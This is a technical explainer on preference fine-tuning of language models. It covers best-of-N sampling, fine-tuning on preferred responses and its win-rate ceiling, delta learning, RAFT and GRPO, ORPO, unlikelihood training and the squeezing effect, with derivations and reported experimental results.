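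$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\max\!\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y)-\nu}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\nu$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses that score below $\nu$ disappear, and above it the weight rises in a straight line. The system uses the N samples to estimate $\nu$, then goes through samples one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. Drawing more samples improves the approximation but doesn't make the target any more aggressive, so Huang and colleagues can guarantee a level below which performance will not fall as N grows. With the right $\beta$ the shortfall matches the best possible rate.

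This works well in the example at $\beta=0.05$, where the target returns C 90% of the time and D 10%, and wins 82% of comparisons, more than best-of-N does at any N. At $\beta=0.01$ it wins only 65%. Choosing $\beta$ is now difficult, as choosing N was, but computation no longer affects the choice.

The measured gains are smaller. With the weakest reward model on GSM8K, pessimism turned the 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain, which is within the margin of error. With the two strongest reward models, best-of-N did slightly better than pessimism on the same problems. Huang and colleagues note that many of the differences are not statistically significant and attribute this to the right-or-wrong scoring, under which best-of-N already performs near its best. The comparison also favours their method, because they tuned $\beta$ but kept N fixed at 8,192.

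### Responses the reference model almost never gives

Even with a perfect scorer or any of these remedies, best-of-N can only return a response that is among its samples. The probability that it returns a given response is therefore at most N times that response's probability under the reference model, which is zero if the model never produces it. For a response with a probability of one in a million, 128 samples give at most about a 0.013% chance, and a 50% chance requires nearly 700,000 samples.

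The divergence formula leads to the same conclusion. Even 60,000 samples move the distribution by no more than about 10 nats, which is very little when spread over a long response. PPO can move it further because it samples from the model as it changes. A response that was very rare at the start may become uncommon after some updates and common after more, if the reward model gives the intermediate steps high scores.

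Best-of-N is most limited on long responses that have to be good in many places at once. If a response has ten independent steps and the reference model gets each one right half the time, only one response in 1,024 is right throughout, and best-of-4 finds one about 0.4% of the time. If a scorer could judge each step separately, the system could draw four versions of every step and keep the best, getting all ten right 52% of the time while generating the same amount of text. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* studies a simplified model in which the reward is an average over independent parts, and finds that selecting whole sequences becomes less efficient as they get longer. Its assumptions are far from real text, where each part depends on what came before, and selecting step by step also requires a reward model that can judge unfinished responses. Beirami and colleagues nevertheless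 report that selecting block by block generally reaches a similar trade-off between reward and divergence with a tenth of the samples.

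## Fine-tuning only on preferred responses

Best-of-N sampling has to generate N responses to every prompt. Preferred-only fine-tuning instead trains the model to give a better response at the first attempt. Developers minimise the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response of each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w)}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big].$$

The method needs no reward model and no frozen reference model. Because the loss trains the model to reproduce the preferred responses, how much the model can improve depends on where those responses come from.

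### The distribution of preferred responses

Suppose both responses in each pair come from the reference model, and let $q(y)$ be the chance that response $y$ beats a fresh reference sample. A pair yields $y$ as its preferred response if $y$ comes first and beats the second response, or comes second and beats the first. Each of these has probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,q(y)$, so the preferred responses follow the distribution

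$$\pi_w(y\mid x)=2\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,q(y).$$

Two samples from the same model are equally likely to win, so $q$ averages 1/2 over the reference model's responses and the probabilities sum to one. The loss equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_w\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ plus a constant, so a flexible enough model trained on unlimited data would match $\pi_w$.

In the example with three responses, $q$ is 0.25 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.90 for C. The formula lowers A's probability from 0.5 to 0.25, and raises B's from 0.3 to 0.39 and C's from 0.2 to 0.36. These are exactly the best-of-2 probabilities, because with noiseless labels the preferred response in a pair is the better of two samples. The labeller has already done the selection, so training only has to store the result in the model's weights.

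Since $q$ is at most 1, no response can become more than twice as likely as it was under the reference model. The optimum that PPO and DPO share has no such limit, because its factor $e^{r/\beta}$ can be arbitrarily large if $\beta$ is small enough. Preferred-only fine-tuning has no setting equivalent to $\beta$.

### A ceiling on the win rate

Zhang and Ranganath prove that a model at this target has a win rate of 0.5 plus twice the variance of $q$. The proof takes one line. The win rate is the average of $q$ over the trained model's responses, so

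$$\text{WinRate}=\sum_y 2\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,q(y)\cdot q(y)=2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[q(y)^2\big]=2\Big(\mathrm{Var}[q]+\tfrac14\Big)=\tfrac12+2\,\mathrm{Var}[q].$$

With many prompts, the variance is the average of the per-prompt variances. If all of a model's responses are equally good, the variance is zero and the method does not improve the model. In the three-response example, the average of $q^2$ is 0.32, so the variance is 0.07 and the win rate is 64%. If rewards are continuous and labels are noiseless, $q$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12 and the win rate is 66.7%.

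No other pattern of preferences can give a win rate above 66.7%. The win rate is the chance that, among three samples from the reference model, the winner between the first two also beats the third. If the comparisons among the three samples fit a ranking, that winner loses only when the third sample is the best, which happens a third of the time. If the comparisons form a cycle, the winner always loses to the third.

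Labelling mistakes lower the win rate further. If labellers pick the worse response with probability $e$, the gain over 50% is multiplied by $1-2e$. With mistakes in 20% of pairs, the win rate in the example drops from 64% to 58%.

Training on more data does not raise the limit on the model's win rate, which is set by $\pi_w$, the distribution of preferred responses. Extra pairs make the training set a closer match to $\pi_w$, and longer training makes the model a closer match to the training set, but neither changes $\pi_w$. Even a model that had memorised every preferred response would, on the training prompts, return responses drawn from $\pi_w$, so its average win rate there would be the same as that of $\pi_w$.

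The ceiling assumes that developers sample from the trained model without changing its probabilities. If they always take the most likely response, the untrained model in the example returns A and wins 25% of comparisons, while the trained one returns B and wins 65%. The benefit then depends on which response is most likely, so the theorem can't predict it.

#### What stricter filtering can do

Keeping the winner of each pair is a fairly weak filter, because many winners are only the better of two poor responses. In the example, a quarter of the pairs consist of A and A. Zhang and Ranganath extend their theorem to any filter. Let $f(y)$ be the chance that response $y$ gets into the training set once the reference model has produced it. The fine-tuned model then aims at $\pi_{\text{ref}}f/\mathbb{E}[f]$, and its win rate for a given prompt is

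$$\text{WinRate}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[f q]}{\mathbb{E}[f]}=\frac12+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f,q)}{\mathbb{E}[f]}.$$

Preferred-only fine-tuning has $f=q$ and $\mathbb{E}[f]=1/2$, which gives the earlier result. A better filter selects more closely for quality (a higher covariance) or keeps fewer responses (a lower denominator) without a proportional drop in covariance. If developers also discard the pairs in which A is the preferred response, the win rate in the example rises from 64% to 77%. If they keep only the 36% of pairs that C wins, it reaches the 90% maximum. Discarding half the pairs at random doesn't raise the win rate, because it halves both the covariance and the denominator.

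Filters like these need information that the labels do not contain, because a pair of two A's looks the same as a pair of two C's. Developers would need a reward model, a rating for each response, or comparisons among more than two responses to the same prompt. Developers can also increase the variance of $q$ before labelling. For this reason, Zhang and Ranganath recommend collecting preferences on more varied responses.

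### A test with a known judge

Zhang and Ranganath also tested how closely real training matches these predictions. They used Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and two human preference datasets, OpenAssistant and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless. For each dataset, they fine-tuned the model on all the responses, both preferred and rejected, so that the responses in the pairs would be typical of the starting model. They then trained a judge model on the human comparisons, replaced the human labels with its judgements, and used the same judge to measure win rates. Since the judge defined which response was better, they could calculate the win rate that each method's target distribution should have.

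On OpenAssistant, preferred-only fine-tuning performed about as predicted. DPO did too when $\beta$ was large, but fell short when $\beta$ was small. PPO fell well short of the prediction. Its target should win more often as $\beta$ shrinks, but the measured win rates were 58% at $\beta=1$, 67% at 0.1, 64% at 0.01 and 62% at 0.001. PPO's best win rate was about equal to the theoretical maximum for preferred-only fine-tuning.

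Errors in the reward model do not seem to explain the shortfall. When Zhang and Ranganath gave PPO the judge's preferences instead of the learned reward, its win rates on OpenAssistant dropped to between 44% and 54%. Across all their reinforcement-learning runs, the final training loss predicted the win rate much better than $\beta$ or the source of the reward did. They conclude that PPO's problem was optimisation, and that a better target helps little if training does not reach it.

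It is unclear how far this applies to well-tuned PPO. The team chose PPO's learning rate from three values, left most other settings at the software's defaults, and measured each win rate on only 100 prompts. The experiment is good evidence that fine-tuning only on preferred responses reliably produces a modest gain, but weaker evidence about how well PPO can perform when experts tune it.

### Responses from a stronger or weaker model

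The 66.7% ceiling does not apply if the responses come from another model. On data like Olmo 3's and SmolLM 3's, where a larger model wrote every preferred response, preferred-only fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the larger one. If the imitation succeeds, the trained model's win rate over the reference model equals the larger model's win rate over it, which can be far above 66.7%.

The fine-tuned model's win rate against the original reference model can also fall below 50%. Suppose both responses in each pair come from a weaker model that gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. The preferred responses are then A 64% of the time, B 26% and C 10%. A model fine-tuned on them wins only 42% of comparisons with the reference model, although every label is correct. In the same pairs, C still beats B and B beats A. DPO trains on these differences, so it can make C more likely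 than it was if C appears often enough.

#### Delta learning

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested this contrast on real models. They propose that a preference pair can improve a model even if both responses are worse than the model's own, as long as one is better than the other. In their first experiment, they took UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, and removed all responses from models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. They then trained two Llama models on the rest, either by supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses or by DPO on the pairs. In a later experiment, they paired the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's own responses with those of the 3-billion-parameter model, always marking the larger model's response as preferred. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding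 and similar skills.

| Model trained | Who wrote the preferred responses | Before | Preferred-only fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Weaker models | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Weaker models | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | The model itself | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

DPO's gains were small, but fine-tuning only on preferred responses lowered the score every time. When Geng and colleagues reversed the labels in the last experiment, so that the smaller model's responses counted as preferred, DPO lowered the score to 63.2. The gain therefore came from which responses were labeled as preferred and was not a side effect of running DPO.

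A simpler experiment measured quality by the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average. Fine-tuning on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4, while DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. DPO learned to add headings even though both responses in each pair had fewer than the model's average. It learned from the difference between the responses, which set no limit on how many headings to add. Fine-tuning only on preferred responses also overshot when those responses had nine headings, raising the average to 24.6.

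The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the version of Tülu 3 before its preference training. Geng and colleagues generated responses with seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and made a preference dataset from each of the 21 pairs of models, always preferring the larger model's response. Supervised fine-tuning improved Tülu only when the responses came from models stronger than Tülu, and stronger models produced larger gains. DPO also improved Tülu with responses from weaker models. Training it to prefer the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen's responses over the 0.5-billion one's raised its average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 59.3, though the 1.5-billion-parameter model itself scored only 45.8.

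DPO reached 63.4 when the 3-billion-parameter Qwen's responses were preferred over those of the 1.5-billion one. This was better than supervised fine-tuning on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen's responses and about as good as DPO on Tülu's original preference data (63.0), which the developers had built using models of up to 72 billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge. However, DPO made Tülu worse when both responses were very strong, with the 72-billion-parameter model preferred over the 32- or 14-billion one. This may be because DPO was lowering the probability of responses that were much better than Tülu's own.

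Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a simple classifier that learns from two imperfect teachers. Training moves the classifier towards the better teacher's labels and away from the worse teacher's. Errors that both teachers share cancel out, and the remaining movement points on average towards the correct answer. Geng and colleagues prove that when the classifier has many parameters, most pairs of unequal teachers improve it, even if it was already better than both. The proof requires training to stop before the classifier picks up too many of the teachers' own errors. It covers logistic regression on randomly generated data, so it is only an analogy for language models.

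#### When imitation was enough

An earlier study, *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024), favoured supervised training. It examined the usual recipe for open models at the time, which was to fine-tune on answers from GPT-3.5 and then apply DPO with GPT-4 as the judge. The DPO step looked very effective, often adding more than ten percentage points to the win rate. But GPT-4 was a much better model than GPT-3.5, so the two steps differed in the quality of their supervision as well as in their algorithm.

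Sharma and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned the same pretrained models on answers that GPT-4 had written to the same prompts. With GPT-4 as the judge, this matched or beat the two-step recipe for every model they tried. They found the same when they replaced GPT-4 with Claude. When GPT-4 wrote the answers for the first step and made the judgements for the second, DPO added little or nothing to fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers alone.

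They illustrate the reason with an artificial problem that has 100 possible responses. The teacher's responses centre on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. Even with 500,000 labelled pairs of the student's responses, preference training with $\beta=0.1$ achieved lower reward than imitating 500,000 of the teacher's responses. The student's pairs contained hardly any excellent responses, so the labels provided little information about them. A smaller $\beta$ would help in principle, but would also increase reliance on a reward model trained on few such responses.

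The two studies agree that the benefit of supervised fine-tuning depends on how much better the source of the responses is than the model being trained. Sharma and colleagues trained models that had only been pretrained on answers from a far stronger model, a setting where imitation should work best. Tülu had already learned from human-written and GPT-4o answers, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that this may have left less to gain from further imitation. They also reported the best of several DPO datasets for each source of preferred responses, which somewhat favours DPO.

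The two studies disagree about whether DPO adds much when the preferred responses are already strong. The question remains open because they used different models and tests. One used GPT-4's preferences, and the other used mostly right-or-wrong benchmarks. Sharma and colleagues also caution against extending their result to human feedback. People may find it easier to recognise an excellent answer than to write one. If so, preferences contain information that human-written answers lack.

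### Training on the best of many samples

Developers without a stronger model can still get better training data through best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses to each prompt and keeps the one that scores highest. A model fine-tuned on these responses is sometimes called a distilled best-of-N model. With a perfect scorer, perfect training and no ties, it matches best-of-N's win rate of N/(N + 1) against the original model while sampling only once per prompt.

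Repeating the procedure with samples from the newly trained model raises the win rate further. A best-of-N response has a rank below $u$ with probability $u^N$, so the best of N such responses has a rank below $u$ with probability $(u^N)^N=u^{N^2}$, the same as for best-of-$N^2$. Two rounds with four samples each therefore match best-of-16, with a win rate of 94.1%. Ordinary preferred-only fine-tuning would reach 88.9% after three rounds if labellers compared fresh pairs from the latest model each time. But an imperfect reward model's errors also compound over the rounds, so repetition causes the same over-optimisation as a large N.

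This procedure has several names, including expert iteration, ReST, rejection-sampling fine-tuning and RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning). STaR, a related method, restarts from the original pretrained model in each round and generates a single response per problem. For mathematics problems, developers usually replace the reward model with a program that checks the final answer, and they keep the correct responses.

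#### How much the rejected responses add

These methods make it possible to test whether a model needs to learn from its bad responses at all. Suppose a correct response earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. The basic reinforcement-learning update is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

and incorrect responses contribute nothing to it. This is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct responses. Scoring incorrect responses −1 adds a negative gradient, but on average it only doubles the update, because $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages zero over the model's own samples. If rejected responses matter, it must be because real training uses a few samples per prompt and makes several updates before drawing new ones.

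Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared RAFT with several methods that also learn from incorrect responses. These included Reinforce, the basic method with rewards of 1 and −1, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO draws several responses to each prompt and scores each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the responses to a prompt are all correct or all wrong, the model learns nothing from that prompt. They also tested RAFT++, which corrects for changes in the model between sampling and updating, and limits the size of that correction.

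They trained two models on about 860,000 mathematics problems, drawing four responses per prompt. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Learns from incorrect responses? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 48.8% | not reported |
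| Reinforce | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ scored within a point of GRPO on both models and beat PPO. Reinforce, which includes incorrect responses in the simplest way, did worse than RAFT++, so including them that way was harmful. Xiong and colleagues traced much of the harm to prompts on which every response was wrong. Training on such prompts teaches the model what to avoid without any example of what to do instead. Removing them improved Reinforce the most, while dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, barely helped.

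Learning only from correct responses limited improvement later in training. RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations, then slowed down and fell behind. Meanwhile, its entropy, a measure of how varied a model's outputs are, dropped much faster than GRPO's. This is probably partly because RAFT keeps training on prompts that the model already answers correctly every time, which makes the sampled solutions more likely and equally good unsampled ones less likely. With less variety, the model finds fewer new solutions to learn from. Loosening the limit on how much an update could raise a token's probability kept the entropy steadier and improved RAFT++'s later results.

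*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also reports that positive-only training reduces entropy, and that responses get progressively shorter. Negative-only training kept entropy high and made responses longer. In these experiments, either kind alone damaged the model's reasoning. Xiong and colleagues judged positive-only training less harshly.

#### Sampling once or continuously

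RAFT draws new responses throughout training, whereas a preference dataset usually contains responses drawn once. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) tested fine-tuning on responses drawn once against GRPO. The task was to carry out a series of operations on a range of integers and report a single number. For each of 100 prompts, Chaudhry drew 192 responses from Qwen3-4B-Base and fine-tuned the model on the correct ones. GRPO used the same prompts and total number of samples (19,200), but drew the samples from the current model over 300 steps. To give fine-tuning a fair test, Chaudhry picked the best of nine configurations for it but ran GRPO with only one.

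With prompts of mixed difficulty, the untrained model solved 67.3% of the test problems when it always chose the most likely next token. One-off fine-tuning reached 69.6% and GRPO 78.8%. Nearly all of GRPO's advantage came from hard problems, where it solved 58% and the fine-tuned models at most 30%. Hard prompts made up a third of the training set but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct responses, because the model rarely solved them. This may be one reason the fine-tuned models did worse on hard problems.

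Removing prompts with all-correct or all-wrong responses did not close most of the gap. Chaudhry had predicted it would, since GRPO ignores such prompts anyway, but on the reduced set fine-tuning scored 66.9% and GRPO 77.8%. Three rounds of fine-tuning with fresh samples reached 70.1%, recovering about 30% of the difference. The rest could come from GRPO's use of incorrect responses or from its far more frequent sampling, and the experiment can't separate the two. The experiment also covered only one artificial task and one small model, with three runs per method.

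Both methods mostly made the model more reliable at what it could already do. With 64 attempts per problem, the model before fine-tuning solved 98% of a subset of the test problems, slightly more than the GRPO models did. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on randomly sampled responses from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%. However, a control run that rewarded only a clearly stated answer, right or wrong, reached 60%. Much of the gain from fine-tuning on correct responses may therefore have come from better formatting.

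Developers also combine the two approaches. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommendation model whose developers first trained separate specialists with GRPO, then fine-tuned a single model on the specialists' successful outputs. All these studies used programs or records to verify answers. If a learned reward model selected the responses instead, it would overrate some of them, and fine-tuning would train the model to produce those too.

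### Why rejected responses can become more likely too

Fine-tuning only on preferred responses can also raise the probability of rejected responses, even though the model never trains on them. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small pretrained model, on only the preferred responses in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, and tracked the log-probabilities of both responses in each pair. The two rose together, and some rejected responses ended up more likely than the preferred ones.

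Hong and colleagues attribute the rise in the rejected response's probability to the loss function, which has no term for that response's tokens. The preferred and rejected responses are usually both in English, address the same question and read like a turn in a conversation. A model pretrained mostly on web text first has to learn these shared features, which makes both responses more likely. Other text that the model might have written, such as a forum post or a list of further questions, becomes less likely.

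This is consistent with the target distribution derived above, which assumes that the reference model wrote both responses. Under that assumption, with continuous rewards and noiseless labels, a model that reaches the target raises the log-probability of preferred responses by 0.19 nats on average and lowers that of rejected ones by 0.81. These changes are tiny for a whole response. If learning the conversational style adds 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token response gains 10 nats, which hides the effect of the preference. Developers can reduce this problem by first fine-tuning on both kinds of response, as Zhang and Ranganath did, so that the model has already learned the style.

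A rejected response can also gain probability for a good reason. In the three-response example, B loses every comparison with C, but its probability should rise from 0.30 to 0.39 because it beats the more common A. The win rate depends on whether better responses gain more probability than worse ones. In the experiment with OPT-350M, the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses stayed close together, so the model had learned the style of the dataset without learning much about which responses people preferred.

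Hong and colleagues responded by adding a second term to the loss, which penalises the model when the odds of the rejected response are high relative to those of the preferred one. They trained the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 and measured its win rate against an older OpenAI model, with GPT-4 as the judge. The combined loss reached 71.8%, compared with 48.4% for supervised fine-tuning alone and 50.6% for supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. Hong and colleagues were testing their own method, and DPO's small gain suggests that their DPO run may have been weak. Still, adding a modest penalty on rejected responses greatly improved on supervised fine-tuning without a reference model.

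## Unlikelihood training

Unlikelihood training is the simplest way to penalize rejected responses in supervised fine-tuning. The name refers to two loss functions that behave very differently. The original, from 2019, pushes a token's probability down less strongly as the model becomes less likely to produce it. The version in the DPO paper pushes hardest on text the model would almost never write, and it usually has no point where training settles.

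### The original penalty on repeated words

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, were trying to stop language models from repeating themselves. When their model always chose the most likely next token, 43% of the n-grams (short runs of consecutive tokens) in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They blamed the standard training loss and added a penalty at each position $t$:

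$$-\log p(x_t)\;-\;\alpha\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}_t}\log\big(1-p(c)\big).$$

Here $x_t$ is the correct next token, $p$ is the model's probability at that position, and $\mathcal{C}_t$ contains the tokens that have already appeared in the text, except $x_t$. The penalty on a token is 4.6 when the model gives it a probability of 0.99, 0.69 at 0.5, and almost zero at 0.01. The penalty requires no labels, because the tokens to penalise are taken from the text.

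Token-level unlikelihood training uses only human-written contexts, whereas a model in use has to continue its own text. Welleck and colleagues therefore added a stage in which the model generates continuations and the loss penalises tokens in repeated sequences. Fewer than 1,500 of these updates substantially reduced repetition.

### The version in the DPO paper

Rafailov and colleagues tested a baseline that drops the "1 −" from the unlikelihood penalty and applies that penalty to the whole rejected response. Its objective is $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$.

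A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. We can compare the two penalties on a single token by differentiating each with respect to that token's logit, which shows how strongly the penalty pushes the logit down.

| Probability of the penalised token | Push from the 2019 penalty ($\alpha p$) | Push from the DPO paper's version ($\alpha(1-p)$) |
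|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90α | 0.10α |
| 0.50 | 0.50α | 0.50α |
| 0.01 | 0.01α | 0.99α |

The 2019 penalty acts on tokens that the model is likely to produce and fades as they become rare. The later version instead grows stronger as tokens become rarer. Its reward for lowering a probability also has no limit, because each halving lowers the loss by 0.69α, whether the probability starts at one half or at one in a billion.

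Applying the 2019 formula to the rejected response's total probability would not work either. A 100-token response might have a probability of $e^{-100}$, so $\log(1-p)$ would be practically zero and the model would learn almost nothing. The 2019 penalty therefore has to work token by token, which would penalise ordinary words that happen to occur in a rejected response.

### When the loss has a finite optimum

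Suppose that both responses in each pair come from the reference model and that the trained model is free to give each response any probability. Let $q(y)$ again be the chance that response $y$ beats a fresh reference sample. The preferred responses follow the distribution $2\pi_{\text{ref}}q$, and by the same argument the rejected ones follow $2\pi_{\text{ref}}(1-q)$. For one prompt, the objective is therefore

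$$\sum_y 2\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\big[q(y)-\alpha\,(1-q(y))\big]\,\log\pi(y).$$

If the square bracket is negative for any response, moving that response's probability towards zero increases the objective without limit. A finite optimum therefore requires

$$\alpha\le\frac{q(y)}{1-q(y)}\quad\text{for every response } y,$$

and the worst response sets the limit. When the condition holds and $\alpha$ is below 1, the optimum and its win rate over the reference model are

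$$\pi_\alpha(y)=2\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\frac{(1+\alpha)\,q(y)-\alpha}{1-\alpha},\qquad \text{WinRate}=\frac12+2\,\frac{1+\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,\mathrm{Var}[q].$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives preferred-only fine-tuning. A positive $\alpha$ multiplies that method's gain over 50% by $(1+\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$.

In the three-response example, A has the lowest $q$, at 0.25, so the limit is 0.25/0.75 = 1/3.

| α | A | B | C | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) |
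|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 64% | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 67% | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.57 |
| 1/3 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 78% | 0.72 |

At $\alpha=0.3$ the model samples only once per prompt and comes close to best-of-4, which wins 77% of comparisons at a divergence of 0.56 nats. Its win rate also exceeds the 66.7% ceiling on preferred-only fine-tuning.

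At $\alpha=0.5$ there is no optimum, because the bracket for A is 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.75 = −0.125. This does little harm in the example. If we follow the gradient with respect to the logits, the probability of A, the worst response, shrinks towards zero while B and C settle at about 0.45 and 0.55, which gives a win rate of 79%.

The condition is harder to meet with real text, because there are many more ways to write a bad response. If rewards are continuous and labels are noiseless, the worst responses always lose, so their $q$ is zero and no positive $\alpha$ meets the condition. Labelling mistakes relax the condition slightly. If labellers choose the worse response 20% of the time, even the worst response wins 20% of its comparisons, and $\alpha$ can be as high as 0.25. At that value, the optimum is the same one that preferred-only fine-tuning would reach with perfect labels, so the penalty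 only corrects for the labellers' mistakes.

The problem is worse with a finite dataset, where a long rejected response usually appears only once and never as a preferred response, so its share of wins is zero. Any positive $\alpha$ then rewards the model for making that response ever less likely. In practice, this effect is limited because training stops and all responses share the same parameters.

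### Common responses can beat better ones

With $\alpha=1$ the loss can also favour the wrong response. The gradient on each response's logit is then constant and equals the share of pairs the response wins minus the share it loses. For example, the reference model might give A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.48 and 0.02, with C still the best and A the worst.

| Response | Reference probability | Chance of beating a reference sample | Share of pairs won minus share lost |
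|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.74 | +0.46 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.99 | +0.04 |

C never loses to another response, but it appears too rarely to win often. B's logit therefore rises about twelve times as fast as C's, and the model ends up always returning B. Its win rate approaches 74%, although a model that always returned C would win 99% of comparisons. With the original probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the net shares are −0.50, +0.18 and +0.32, and the model moves towards C. The result depends on both how good a response is and how common it is.

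On the same pairs, DPO's shrinking weight slows the drift but doesn't end it, because the gap between B and A keeps growing as long as the labels never disagree. If 20% of the labels on a pair are reversed, DPO's loss on that pair is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by 1.39, so DPO stops widening the gap at that point. Unlikelihood training with $\alpha=1$ has no such stopping point unless every response wins exactly half of its comparisons.

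With enough training, DPO's weight also corrects the bias towards common responses. As the model learns to rank the many pairs of A and B correctly, their weight falls, and the rare pairs of B and C start to matter. In a calculation with these three responses and $\beta=0.1$, B's log-probability first rises by about nine nats relative to C's before the trend reverses, and C becomes more likely than B only much later. A developer who stopped training when the trend reversed would have a model that almost never returned C, the best answer.

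### Degenerate summaries

On real text, the unlimited push can destroy the model's output. Rafailov and colleagues trained a model this way to summarise Reddit posts and printed two of its summaries. Both consist mostly of the word "when", although unlikelihood training in its original form was invented to prevent repetition. The summary of a post about a woman who did not answer a man's text messages for a day starts with "girl" and then repeats "when" almost without interruption. The summary of a post about accidentally kicking an old woman at a funeral contains a few words about an old woman tripping before the same repetition begins.

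Rafailov and colleagues report that the method generally fails to give meaningful responses on complex tasks. They included it in their comparisons on film reviews but not on summarisation or dialogue. They attribute the failure to minimising the rejected response's likelihood without constraint, and take it as evidence that DPO's weight is important. Two samples are too few to show how the collapse depends on $\alpha$ or on the length of training. The finite-optimum condition suggests that a small $\alpha$ and early stopping would delay it.

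### The squeezing effect

The loss asks only for lower probability on the rejected response, so why should the model start to repeat a word? Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trace this to the softmax function. Suppose a training step of size $\eta$ lowers $\log p_N$ for a penalised token N. The logit of N falls by $\eta(1-p_N)$, and the logit of every other token $i$ rises by $\eta p_i$. Tokens that were already likely get the largest lift. After the probabilities have been rescaled to sum to one, the log-probability of token $i$ has changed by approximately

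$$\eta\Big(p_i+p_N-\sum_j p_j^2\Big).$$

The following table gives the exact result of one step with $\eta=1$ on four possible tokens.

| Token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.900 | 0.957 |
| Second | 0.070 | 0.032 |
| Third | 0.020 | 0.009 |
| Penalised | 0.010 | 0.002 |

The penalised token's probability fell by only 0.008, but the most likely token's rose by 0.057. The rest of that gain came from the other two tokens, which were not penalised but each lost more than half their probability. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and prove it for logistic regression.

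The effect is strongest when the penalised token is already rare and the distribution has a sharp peak. If the step had penalised a token with a probability of 0.9, the formula would have been positive for all the other tokens, and each would have gained probability. This is one reason on-policy data suits methods with a negative gradient. Rejected responses sampled from the current model are usually fairly likely under it, while those from another model may be very unlikely.

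Ren and Sutherland then looked for the effect in real models, using Pythia and Qwen models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 pairs from each of two preference datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of both responses and of others, including paraphrases of the two and unrelated sentences. During DPO, the log-probability of every tracked response fell, including the preferred one. To find where the probability had gone, they took the model's most likely next token at each position of the preferred response and added up the log-probabilities of these tokens. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred responses by less, from −130 to −90.

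A model that puts more and more probability on its top choice at each step easily falls into a loop. This would explain the repeated "when", although Ren and Sutherland studied DPO, not unlikelihood training. DPO's shrinking weight does not fully prevent the effect. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), on models that process both images and text, finds it in pairs whose rejected response is easy to tell apart from the preferred one. The loss on such pairs is small, but DPO often still pushes the rejected response's probability down too strongly.

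### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the preference loss during training. This is harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses, such as paraphrases, but they call it catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

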